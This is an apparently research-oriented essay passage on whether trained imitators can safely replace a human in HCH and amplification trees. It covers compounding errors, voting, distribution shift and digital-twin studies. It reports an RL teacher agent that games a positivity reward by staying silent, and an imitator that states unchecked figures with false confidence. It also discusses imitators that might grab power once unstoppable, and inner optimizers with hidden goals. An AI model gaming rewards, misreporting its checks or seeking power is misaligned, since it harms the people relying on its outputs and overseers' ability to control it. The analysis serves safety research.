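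Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the real human with the remaining probability. They proved an upper limit on the imitator's probability of causing any event that would have been unlikely with the human in charge throughout, while requests to the human become rarer. In a simulation of a travel agent with fussy clients, the imitator asked the human about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. The proof requires a correct model of the human to be among the candidates, which is easy to arrange for a simulated travel agent with about half a million candidate models but very hard for a real person.

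### What a low loss per word can hide

Training reports a prediction loss per word or word fragment, and a loss that looks tiny there can be large for a whole answer. The relevant quantity is the excess loss, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of the human. Its unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Suppose the excess is 0.001 nats per word. Excess losses add up along an answer, so 200 words make 0.2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the distance between the two distributions over whole answers:

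$$D_{\text{TV}} \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2} \approx 0.32.$$

Two very different models could have this excess loss of about 0.2 nats. The first gives a probability of 52.2% to one of two equally good words at each of 200 places where the human would choose evenly between them. The second matches the human perfectly 82% of the time, but 18% of the time it gives an answer that no decent person would give. The first model is harmless, although its total variation distance from the human, about 0.25, is larger than the second's 0.18.

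The excess loss limits how often such alien answers can occur. It adds up over nodes as well as words, so let $K$ be the total for the tree, again on the questions of the human tree. If the human tree never gives a harmful answer, the imitated tree gives one with probability at most $1 - e^{-K}$, which is slightly less than $K$. If the human tree gives one with probability $p$, the limit is $2p + K$, which follows from an inequality that Foster, Block and Misra (2024) use in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

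Adding the losses before converting them to a distance can also give a much tighter bound than adding the distances. An excess loss of 0.000002 nats at a node allows a distance of up to 0.001. Over 364 nodes, those distances add up to as much as 0.364. The losses add up to 0.000728 nats, which by Pinsker's inequality allows a distance of at most 0.019. The second bound is tighter because a loss that low at each node rules out the worst kind of departure, such as giving an alien answer once in a thousand times. A model that did that would have an excess loss of about 0.001 nats, 500 times as much.

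We can't determine the excess from a training run's reported loss, because that loss also includes the human's own unpredictability. Even a perfect model of someone who is equally likely to choose either of two words has a loss of 0.69 nats on that choice. To know that 0.001 of the total is excess, we'd have to know how much comes from the human's unpredictability to three decimal places.

### What imitation theory proves about long sequences

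People who train robots and game-playing programs by imitation ran into accumulated error long before anyone proposed HCH. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a model learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, and errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the driver encounters. Over $T$ steps, the chance of any error is at most about $T\epsilon$. But after one error the car may be somewhere the driver never went, and the model may then err at every remaining step. The expected number of errors can approach $T^2\epsilon$, which is ten for 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001. If errors were independent, the average would be 0.1.

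Some problems do behave this badly, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their remedy, DAgger, is to let the learner act, ask the expert what they would have done in each situation that arises, and add those answers to the training data. If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, total error with DAgger grows only in proportion to $T$.

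HCH gives one final answer, and errors can ruin it only once, so the second factor of $T$ drops out. This leaves the number of nodes times the error per node, as in the side-by-side bound. Recovery also matters in a tree, because an imitator that has learned to ask again after a garbled reply stops some errors from passing upwards.

Foster and colleagues proved that even the dependence on length can disappear. Consider an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that minimizes the prediction loss over $n$ complete demonstrations. With probability at least $1 - \eta$, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

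$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\eta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. The length of the task doesn't appear. The proof runs learner and expert side by side and considers the chance that they differ anywhere. That chance is the same whether the learner or the expert is driving, so the learner's behaviour in unfamiliar places never enters the calculation.

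In the experiments, error did not grow significantly as the task got longer for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. Error did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings needed a more complicated network to represent the expert.

The theorem requires the same model to act at every step, since using a separate model for each step brings back the dependence on length. HCH can meet this condition because a single imitator can fill every node. But people vary in their answers, and for a variable expert the guaranteed error can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

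The number $n$ is a bigger obstacle. It counts complete demonstrations, and for a large tree each demonstration is a whole tree answered by humans, which nobody has. A model can learn from single nodes instead, but then the guarantee covers only a single node, and a tree of a million nodes multiplies the error by a million. Even with a human who always answers the same question the same way, keeping the total error near 1% would take over a hundred million recorded answers, about a hundred times the number of nodes in the tree. In practice models often learn from far less data than such guarantees require, but the guarantees don't apply in those cases.

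The theorem also requires one of the candidate models to match the expert exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when none does. They found problems where the best available model stays close to the expert at any length, but training to predict the next word fragment picks a different model, whose error grows with the length of the sequence. They proved that no training objective that adds up separate losses for each step can avoid this in general. Another method can, but it takes an impractical amount of computing. A network is unlikely to match a person exactly, so this result fits HCH better than the more optimistic theorem does. More data may therefore not remove the error at each node, in which case a bigger tree has more total error.

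### Asking the same question several times

The usual way to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts is redundancy. Suppose an imitator gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, and a program calls it five times and takes the majority. If the errors are independent, at least three of the five must go wrong together, and the error rate falls to

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.86\%.$$

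If all five calls share the same error, the rate stays at 10%.

Repeated calls to one model fall between these cases. The random draws may be independent, but some questions are harder than others for that model. If it errs 10% of the time on every question, voting works as calculated. If it always errs on one question in ten, voting achieves nothing. And if it errs 60% of the time on a sixth of the questions and never on the rest, five votes raise the overall error rate from 10% to 11.4%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* states the general rule: as votes accumulate, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. That 2026 paper also gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of $N$ correlated ones is worth:

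$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

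Voting works well when errors scatter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. This helps because correct solutions end at the same number, while wrong ones go wrong in different places. Many questions in an HCH tree are different because they require a judgment or a good way to split a problem.

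Voting can also move an accurate imitator away from the human. If the person picks B seven times in ten, a perfect imitator does too, but the majority of five calls picks B 84% of the time. The majority's answer may well be better, but it's no longer the human's answer in the sense the argument for substitution requires, so anyone who uses voting has to defend the new tree with a different argument.

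### Reliability amplification

In October 2016, Christiano observed that combining many weak agents into a stronger one makes the result less reliable. If ten agents each fail 1% of the time and any one of them can spoil the outcome, the group fails almost 10% of the time. Repeating the process can raise even a tiny failure rate to nearly 1. He called the opposite task "reliability amplification". It starts with an agent within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of a benign one and aims to build a similarly capable agent that is much closer to benign.

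Christiano proposes drawing three agents, letting them talk, and having each propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and ties for first place are broken at random. If each agent has a 1% chance of being bad, two or more are bad only about 0.03% of the time, which he was willing to neglect. Exactly one is bad about 2.9% of the time, and picking a proposal at random in those cases would bring the failure rate back to about 1%. So the scheme improves on a single agent only if good agents can recognise one another's proposals better than chance.

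If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, three good agents will probably propose three different answers, and they may not be able to tell which proposals are good. If they can't, the failure rate never falls below 1%. For a task with many steps, the agents also have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue, or the first vote gives control to one agent. Christiano also assumed that the agents have similar abilities, since a much cleverer bad agent could persuade the other two.

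The approach works only if reliability amplification reduces the failure rate by more than building a stronger agent multiplies it, without using up the gain in ability. If two good agents can always outvote a bad one, amplification reduces the rate from $\epsilon$ to roughly $\epsilon^2$, which easily outweighs the increase when $\epsilon$ is small enough. Christiano thought it more likely that the rate would fall only by a constant factor. Success would then depend on the particular numbers, and he considered it plausible but not certain.

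The scheme also needs the agents to fail independently. Christiano assumes that a good agent is good on every input and that the risk is drawing a bad agent. Taking a vote among three calls to one trained network doesn't reduce that risk, because all three calls come from the same draw. Three separately trained networks would be closer to what he had in mind, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they would still share many errors. Christiano treated inputs that reliably make an agent fail as a different problem, which he called security amplification.

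*Prize for probable problems*, Christiano's 2018 post offering $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, still listed errors that are "amplified by amplification" as a possible fatal flaw. One commenter argued that if each round of training has some fixed chance of a dangerous mistake, enough rounds make one almost certain, so the chance would have to shrink quickly from round to round. Christiano replied, much as he had to Yudkowsky, that an agent may guess wrongly about what he wants, as long as it treats the guess as provisional and does nothing irreversible. He was optimistic that a model could learn never to break that condition, but admitted this might be "the diciest part of the scheme".

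A little evidence suggests that errors don't always grow. In a small experiment with iterated amplification, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, the trained model became more reliable than the error-prone overseer it learned from. This may be because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn. We would still expect a model to copy systematic mistakes, which do follow a pattern.

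### When an imitator takes its own words as evidence

A predictor can also go wrong while matching its training records perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model that learns from many such games, without being told where the prize was, correctly predicts that the expert opens each box half the time. It also learns that whichever box the expert opens has the prize in it. When the model plays, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own choice as if an expert had made it. The true chance of a prize is one half.

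In symbols, let $\theta$ be what the expert knows, $a$ the action and $o$ what happens next. A model watching the expert should update its beliefs by

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ represents the evidence about $\theta$ in the expert's choice. When the model has chosen $a$ itself, without access to $\theta$, the choice is no evidence about $\theta$ and the factor should be removed. An ordinary sequence predictor keeps it, and Ortega and colleagues call the result self-delusion. They simulated a game with five slot machines in which the expert usually, but not always, plays the best one. In two of the three runs they show, a model that kept the factor settled on a wrong machine and continued to play it despite losing most rounds. With the factor removed, the model tried several machines and was mostly playing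 the best one by the end of all three runs.

The same thing can happen inside a node. Suppose the recorded human sometimes writes "I've checked the tunnel figures" before giving a cost, but only after checking them. An imitator with no access to the figures will produce that sentence about as often as the human did. The sentence then becomes part of the text the imitator continues from, so it states a cost with the confidence of someone who has checked. A reader higher in the tree sees a firm number and has no reason to ask again.

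The prediction loss would not reveal this problem, because the model's predictions are as good as possible given only the recorded text. The side-by-side bound does reflect it if $\delta$ compares the imitator with a human who has seen the figures. In the box game that distance is 0.5, because the expert always opens the right box and the model opens it half the time. So the bound is reliable only to the extent that $x_v$ contains everything the human used to answer.

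HCH comes closer to meeting that assumption than most uses of imitation, because its copies start fresh. What the person always knows is the same at every node, so a model can learn it from the records. The danger is information that varies and goes unrecorded, such as a web page the person looked up or a conversation they had that morning. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the observations already reveal what the expert knew. Otherwise, more data and a bigger model won't remove it.

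Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and having the expert, who knows $\theta$, show what they would do next. This resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. Their method needs the human to be present, and in 2021 they called learning the same thing from recordings alone an open problem. They also warned that retraining a model on its own output will only confirm its delusions. Iterated amplification runs that risk whenever it trains a new model on transcripts in which an earlier model stood in for the human.

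## Subquestions unlike anything in the training data

An imitator learns from recorded questions (training questions) but then has to answer questions that other nodes make up (tree questions). The side-by-side bound adds up the imitator's distance from the human on tree questions, but training measures that distance only on training questions. If the two sets differ, a model can do very well in training and still fail in the tree.

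### Where odd questions come from

Many questions in the tree are pieces of a larger question, stated with little of its context. In the transit example, one copy is asked how to weigh money spent now against money spent later, and the question doesn't mention a city, a tunnel or what the answer is for. A colleague who asked this over lunch would usually explain why they wanted to know. Whoever writes a subquestion has to decide how much context to include, and will sometimes leave out something the next copy needs.

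Other nodes have to work out how to split a question into subquestions. People seldom write down how they decided what to ask, so a record of ordinary questions and answers may contain almost no examples of this. Yet about a third of the nodes in the tree (121 of 364) have to do it.

Technical work leads to questions that people rarely ask each other, such as whether line 14 of a proof still holds when *k* becomes *k* + 1. Earlier answers also shape later questions. If a model tends to shorten "construction cost" to "cc", nodes further down will receive questions about "cc" that no person ever wrote. A mistaken answer can lead to a question with a false assumption, and the answer to that question may be even stranger.

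Researchers can't collect the right examples beforehand without running the full human tree. They can run small human trees, but these don't show what questions arise ten levels down. They can also run the imitated tree and have the person answer some of its questions, much as OpenAI's book-summarizing team showed its labelers model-written summaries. This helps, although the retrained model will write somewhat different questions.

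### A low error rate can hide a total failure

Suppose the imitator departs from the human on 0.1% of training questions. These errors might be spread thinly over every kind of question, or they might all fall on one type that makes up one training question in 1,000 and that the imitator always gets wrong. The average error rate is the same in both cases. In the second case, a test of 500 randomly chosen training questions has a 61% chance of containing no questions of that type, and it takes about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

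Now suppose that this type makes up one tree question in 50. A 364-node run will meet it about seven times, and the chance of avoiding it altogether is less than one in a thousand. In general, let $p(x)$ be the share of training questions that are of type $x$, let $q(x)$ be the share among tree questions, and let $\delta(x)$ be the imitator's distance from the human on that type. Then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\delta(x) \;\leq\; C \sum_x p(x)\,\delta(x), \qquad C = \max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

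In the example, $C$ is 20, so an average error of 0.1% in training allows up to 2% in the tree. If a type of question never appears in training, $p(x)$ is zero and the inequality sets no limit.

The harm also depends on where in the tree the bad type of question appears. A failure at a leaf produces one bad answer, which the node above may detect. If the top node splits its question badly, every node below it may do good work on the wrong problem.

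This arithmetic shows only what could happen when the average error is low. Networks often handle kinds of question that were absent from their training data, and researchers have to measure how often they do.

### Wrong answers and missing refusals

Some of an imitator's mistakes are easier to catch because another node can redo the calculation. Suppose a subquestion asks for the present value of 40 years of tunnel maintenance at 2 million a year, using a 3.5% discount rate. The answer is about 43 million, but an imitator that fails to discount will answer 80 million.

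Suppose instead that the question says "at the rate agreed above", and nothing above gives a rate. The human would write back that the rate is missing. An imitator that has seen thousands of complete finance questions and few incomplete ones may assume a common rate and return 43 million. The reply looks like a good one, so the nodes above have no reason to question it. An imitator could also answer a threat or a manipulative argument as if it were an ordinary question, where the human would have noticed and refused.

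The way a study of imitation collects answers can prevent it from detecting this failure. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of models that imitate particular people. The study's program called the model again if it hadn't answered every question in the required format. The study could therefore measure how well the models' answers matched people's, but not whether a model would decline to answer when the person it imitates would.

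### Can an imitator learn during the task?

A person who meets an unfamiliar problem can study it until it becomes familiar. In March 2026 an alignment researcher argued that current imitators can't copy this ability. The researcher gave the example of a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, as it plays. If we train an imitator on a recording of the program's progress and then fix the imitator's weights, it may play as well as the program did by the end. But the researcher doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without making any. Likewise, a model might imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it couldn't imitate the month of study.

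Language models can use new material in their prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The sceptic doubts that this learning goes very deep, and predicts that a model trained without any linear algebra would fail on hard questions about it even if given the textbooks to read. To produce each word fragment, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, then starts again at the first layer for the next fragment. The ideas of linear algebra build on one another, and there may be too few layers to work through them all in one pass.

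Several readers replied that a model can write notes. The last layers' conclusions go into the text and the first layers read them on the next pass, so the chain of reasoning can be much longer than the number of layers. Training could also teach a model to write the explanations that are easiest for it to use. The sceptic answered that notes are just more textbook, and that a model that can't understand the textbook in one pass won't understand its own notes either. Nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment when they debated it. One reader ran a much smaller experiment, training a network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and the network was still learning successfully at round 100.

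Another alignment researcher, who hopes to build safe AI through imitation alone, conceded that reading with fixed weights won't be enough, but thinks an imitator could keep changing its weights as it works, having learned how to do so from the way people learn. The two researchers discussed a hypothetical model that studies the record of a chess program improving from beginner to grandmaster, and then has to continue that improvement until it is far better than any person. Both agreed that a present-day model with fixed weights couldn't do this. The defender of imitation thought a future imitator could, if it could also play practice games.

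Weight changes during the task raise a safety problem if they serve any goal other than imitation. The sceptic gave the example of a program that learns Pac-Man by imitating people who are all very nice to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by trying to raise its score, it will soon stop being nice to the ghosts. The argument for trusting an imitator applies only to the program before this further learning. The defender wanted every weight change to serve imitation, which would avoid the problem, but nobody has yet shown how to make such a system learn as people do over months.

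This limit matters little in HCH with short sessions, because the human can't learn much in 15 minutes either. The sceptic allowed that a future model might reproduce what a country of geniuses could do in one minute, since people usually take much longer than that to form and absorb new concepts. It also doesn't matter that, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes, what a model learns in context vanishes when the conversation ends, because HCH's copies forget everything between questions by design. The limit could matter more in longer sessions. In Yudkowsky's example, copies who know only arithmetic in the morning can learn algebra by evening, and an HCH tree might depend on their doing so. If the sceptic is right, an imitator that answers as those people do in the morning could still be a poor substitute for them by evening.

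In March 2026, the sceptic wrote that models were not coming up with useful new concepts in mathematics. AI results from later that year make this claim harder to maintain, although a new proof doesn't necessarily contain a new concept. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, working from a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization, the study of how to find the best choice under constraints.

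But these results are weak evidence about pure imitators. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents penalized for straying from a purely predictive base model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly attributes advances beyond past human practice to models combined with aids such as search, reinforcement learning or evaluation. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check many proofs and so provide the reward. If a system learned to prove theorems that way, its success is evidence that AI can do original work over long stretches, but not that a model trained only to predict what a person would say could do the same. The argument for substitution doesn't cover systems trained with reinforcement learning, and we don't know whether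 pure imitators would be as capable.

### What a careful imitator does without evidence

It might seem that a sufficiently careful imitator would never do anything in a new situation that the human wouldn't do. Cohen and colleagues show why being careful has nearly the opposite effect. They consider an ideal imitator that uses Bayesian reasoning, which means that it keeps many candidate models of the human and weights each by how plausible it is. Its prediction is the weighted average

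$$\xi(a \mid x) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid x)\,\nu(a \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is everything seen so far, $a$ is a possible next action, $\nu$ is a candidate model, and $w(\nu \mid x)$ is its current weight. Simpler candidates start with more weight, because each extra bit in a candidate's shortest program halves its starting weight.

Suppose that no training question was in Latin, and a subquestion in Latin now arrives. For any candidate $\nu$ that has predicted the human well, there is another candidate, $\nu'$, that behaves exactly like $\nu$ until it receives Latin and returns a blank page from then on. Describing $\nu'$ takes $\Delta$ extra bits, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $\nu$. The two make identical predictions until the Latin arrives, so earlier data cannot change the ratio of their weights. The imitator therefore gives the blank page a probability of roughly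 $2^{-\Delta}$ or more when the Latin arrives, even if the human would never return one.

A $\Delta$ of 14 bits corresponds to about one chance in 16,000. The imitator can almost rule out complicated behaviour, which takes many more bits, but it has the most trouble ruling out simple behaviour. More data helps only by making new situations rarer or more complicated, and it does this extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

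A chance of one in 16,000 would rarely matter if a program drew only one answer at each node. The danger grows when the program searches through many of the imitator's possible answers. Suppose an imitator gives some alien answer once in a thousand times, and a program draws a thousand answers and keeps whichever scores highest. The alien answer has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and the program will choose it if it outscores the rest.

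Reinforcement learning can search far more thoroughly. Developers usually try to limit its effect by penalizing the trained agent for moving away from the imitator, as measured by KL divergence. If the imitator gives an action probability $p$, making that action certain adds $\ln(1/p)$ nats of divergence. In the Latin example, always returning the blank page would add at most about 9.7 nats in total, because the candidate that returned the first blank page also predicts all the later ones. The penalty therefore limits how far the agent can move from the imitator, but it doesn't ensure that the agent stays close to the human.

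To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student, and a second model rewarded the teacher for how positive the student's replies sounded. A penalty measured how far the teacher diverged from Mixtral's own predictions, and the agent was allowed a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which was good enough, and staying silent added almost nothing to the penalty after the initial divergence.

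With an allowance of 10 nats, the agent can make certain an event to which the imitator assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000 per conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. When another model compared the transcripts, it chose Mixtral's original teacher over the 10-nat agent in about 85% of cases. The agent was silent at least as often in longer conversations with the same total allowance.

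The theorem concerns an ideal reasoner that considers every possible program, which no real network does. Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. But the experiment supports the claim that matters most for HCH, that anything searching for simple, inhuman behaviour in an imitator can find it. Cohen and colleagues would prefer an imitator that asks the human when its candidate models disagree, as in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's design.

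This also affects Cohen and Hutter's claim that an imitator very likely wouldn't cause human extinction. One reader objected that nobody has ever had the chance to dominate everyone else, and that the historical record reflects people's abilities more than their wishes. A defender replied that someone who has just received ten million dollars has little reason to gamble it for ten trillion. The defender added that people gain power gradually, so a good imitator would treat a sudden leap as out of character. The objector would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take the ten trillion without other people's consent, given the ability.

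For the Bayesian imitator, suddenly gaining power is a new event, like the question in Latin. The record fits both "behaves like this person" and "behaves like this person until nobody can stop it". We hardly understand the human tree any better in this case, because we don't know what the person would do either. The objector still expected imitators to be safe, mainly because they wouldn't be very powerful, but that gives little reassurance about a system meant to give one person the help of a billion copies.

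### How closely models match particular people

Researchers have measured how well models reproduce individual people's answers, though not in HCH trees. Their subjects were mostly ordinary survey participants who each supplied a few hours of data. HCH would imitate one carefully chosen person who could supply far more, so these studies may underestimate how accurately a model could imitate that person.

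Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, which asks about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, twice, two weeks apart. The 2024 version of the study reported an accuracy of 85%, calculated by dividing the rate at which the model matched participants' answers by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

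A later revision used Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and gave it both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions. The model picked the person's own answer 72.8% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Choosing each question's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. A smaller model did somewhat better, at 75.2%, after training on other participants' answers to the same questions. HCH would not have such answers for a question nobody had asked before.

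This gap gives a rough minimum for the distance that matters in a tree, the main model's average total variation distance from the person. If we treat a person's two answers to a question as separate draws from the same distribution, that distance is at least 0.795 − 0.728 = 0.067. Over 364 nodes, this adds up to more than 24. A bound on a probability is useful only below 1, so the side-by-side bound guarantees nothing. Most of these mismatches would be harmless, but the bound doesn't distinguish them from the harmful ones.

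The mega-study by Peng and colleagues was less encouraging. They ran 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and compared people's answers with those of their "digital twins" on 164 outcomes. Each twin was the language model GPT-4.1, prompted with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Participants had spent an average of 2.42 hours answering those questions, according to *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which describes the data set.

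On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and politics. Random answers scored 0.629. So hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to the accuracy the model achieved with demographics alone. They helped more with ranking people, such as predicting who would be keener on a product, but the average correlation between twins and people was still only about 0.20.

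The language model was only one of the limitations. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical program for each outcome on the actual answers of up to 650 participants. These programs used the same personal information as the twins, and the correlation between their predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. Even 500 of a person's answers may be of little help in predicting what they will do in a new situation. An HCH team could ask its human many more questions, but it would still have to find out which ones are informative.

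Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what they asked. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but by their estimate, participants had still stated the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions in their interviews, and had given some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new things. With less personal information, models can do even worse. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), none of four models predicted individuals' survey responses better than a simple table of answers by demographic group, and all four did worse than the table on questions about values across cultures.

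### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar ones

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt so far to train a general imitator of human choices. The researchers fine-tuned Llama, an open language model, on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested it on people and experiments that were not in the training data, measuring prediction loss in nats per choice, where lower is better.

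| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar kind of task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur beat the alternatives in every row, which is good evidence that imitation can carry over to somewhat unfamiliar tasks. The loss is much higher for logical reasoning, perhaps partly because people's answers are harder to predict when there are more options or more ways to go wrong. The comparison with Llama still shows that training on other tasks helped.

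These losses come from predicting one choice at a time, after reading the person's real earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested what happens when Centaur continues from its own choices instead. In one task, a player chooses between two slot machines that pay 80% and 20% of the time. After 50 rounds the odds swap, and people usually switch machines a few rounds later. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the old machine to the end.

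A good predictor can do this by always predicting that the player will choose the same machine as last time. This prediction is right on almost every round because people seldom switch, but a program that follows the same rule for its own choices never switches. A predictor can therefore have low average loss and still miss the one decision that the task was designed to test. In an HCH tree, the corresponding mistake would be to continue a line of questioning long after the person would have given it up.

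Namazova and colleagues also tried a card-sorting task that was not in Centaur's training, where players must discover a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a small model built for that task, and made many more errors than people when it played. The evidence on tasks that Centaur had trained on is mixed. Binz and colleagues had it play a task about exploring uncertain options, with its own earlier choices as input, and reported that it explored much as people do. Namazova and colleagues tested the same task and didn't find the human pattern. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur models behaviour but leaves out cognition. If so, a good fit on known tasks gives us less reason to expect a good fit on new ones.

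In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained models to match how groups of people answer survey questions. The models could also do this on unseen questions in the same subject area, but their success in other areas depended on how closely the topics were related. Training could also damage apparently unrelated skills, such as creativity, which is a particular concern for an imitator that has to think of good subquestions.

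*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with a specially trained model small enough for a laptop. On the kinds of opinion survey the small model had learned from, both had an average total variation distance of about 0.061 from the real distribution of answers. On new questions, the small model's distance was 0.047 and Claude's was 0.033. Both did better on the new questions, so novelty alone didn't make them harder, but the small model fell behind Claude. These distances are for whole groups of people, and a model can match a group closely while being wrong about most of its members.

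Peng and colleagues found a clearer effect of familiarity when they tested defaults, the options that apply if people do nothing. People tend to stick with the default, as a classic psychology experiment shows. The twins showed a strong default effect in that experiment but none in a newly designed one. The classic result was probably in their training text. Testing an HCH imitator on well-known problems can therefore mislead, because the imitator may reproduce what people do on those problems without being able to predict what they would do on others.

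Familiarity isn't the only thing that affects how well a model imitates someone. Park and colleagues' participants also played well-known economic games for real money, and the model predicted their choices no better from a two-hour interview than from basic demographic facts. The model's own choices were closer than people's to those that would earn the most money. What people say about their lives may not be enough to predict what they will do when money is at stake.

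### Copies that drift towards the average

Imitators' answers also tend to vary too little from person to person. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. When Park and colleagues prompted with demographic facts alone, the standard deviation was only 70% of the human figure. Adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), many models did reasonably well for people who scored near the middle on a trait and less well for those at either end.

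*Six misconceptions about large language models* attributes much of the blandness of AI text to how developers tune models and sample from them, so prediction doesn't make this problem inevitable. A team could reduce it by sampling properly and training on one person's answers.

The main danger for HCH is that the imitator loses the qualities the human was chosen for. Peng and colleagues found that a twin's answers were, on average, closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to those of its own human. If that happened in HCH, a tree meant to contain copies of an unusually careful person would partly contain copies of a generic model. Better information can reverse this. With interviews and surveys, Park and colleagues' model agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64% of the time. But the person chosen for HCH would presumably be unusual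 in ways that matter, such as being quicker than most to say that a question makes no sense, and imitation tends to be weakest at the extremes.

The twins also differed from their humans in consistent directions. They knew more, reasoned more like textbook decision-makers and seemed more inclined to give socially desirable answers. An imitator with these tendencies might seem more trustworthy than the person it copies, but its good answers would be weaker evidence of how it will behave on new questions.

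People also found the twins hard to predict. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to forecast the results of five experiments for humans and for twins. The true effect fell within the range of the forecasts in all five experiments for humans, but in only two for twins. Much of our confidence in the human at a node comes from being able to guess how such a person would handle a question nobody has asked before, and these forecasters were much worse at guessing what the imitators would do.

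## Whether an imitator could contain an optimizer with its own goal

The errors described so far have ordinary causes, such as too little data about the person or questions unlike those in training. They may do damage, but nothing selects them for it. If an optimizer inside the model chose the errors, as Yudkowsky feared, a very low error rate would be little reassurance, because the few departures from the human could come where they matter most.

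### Matching the human by pursuing something else

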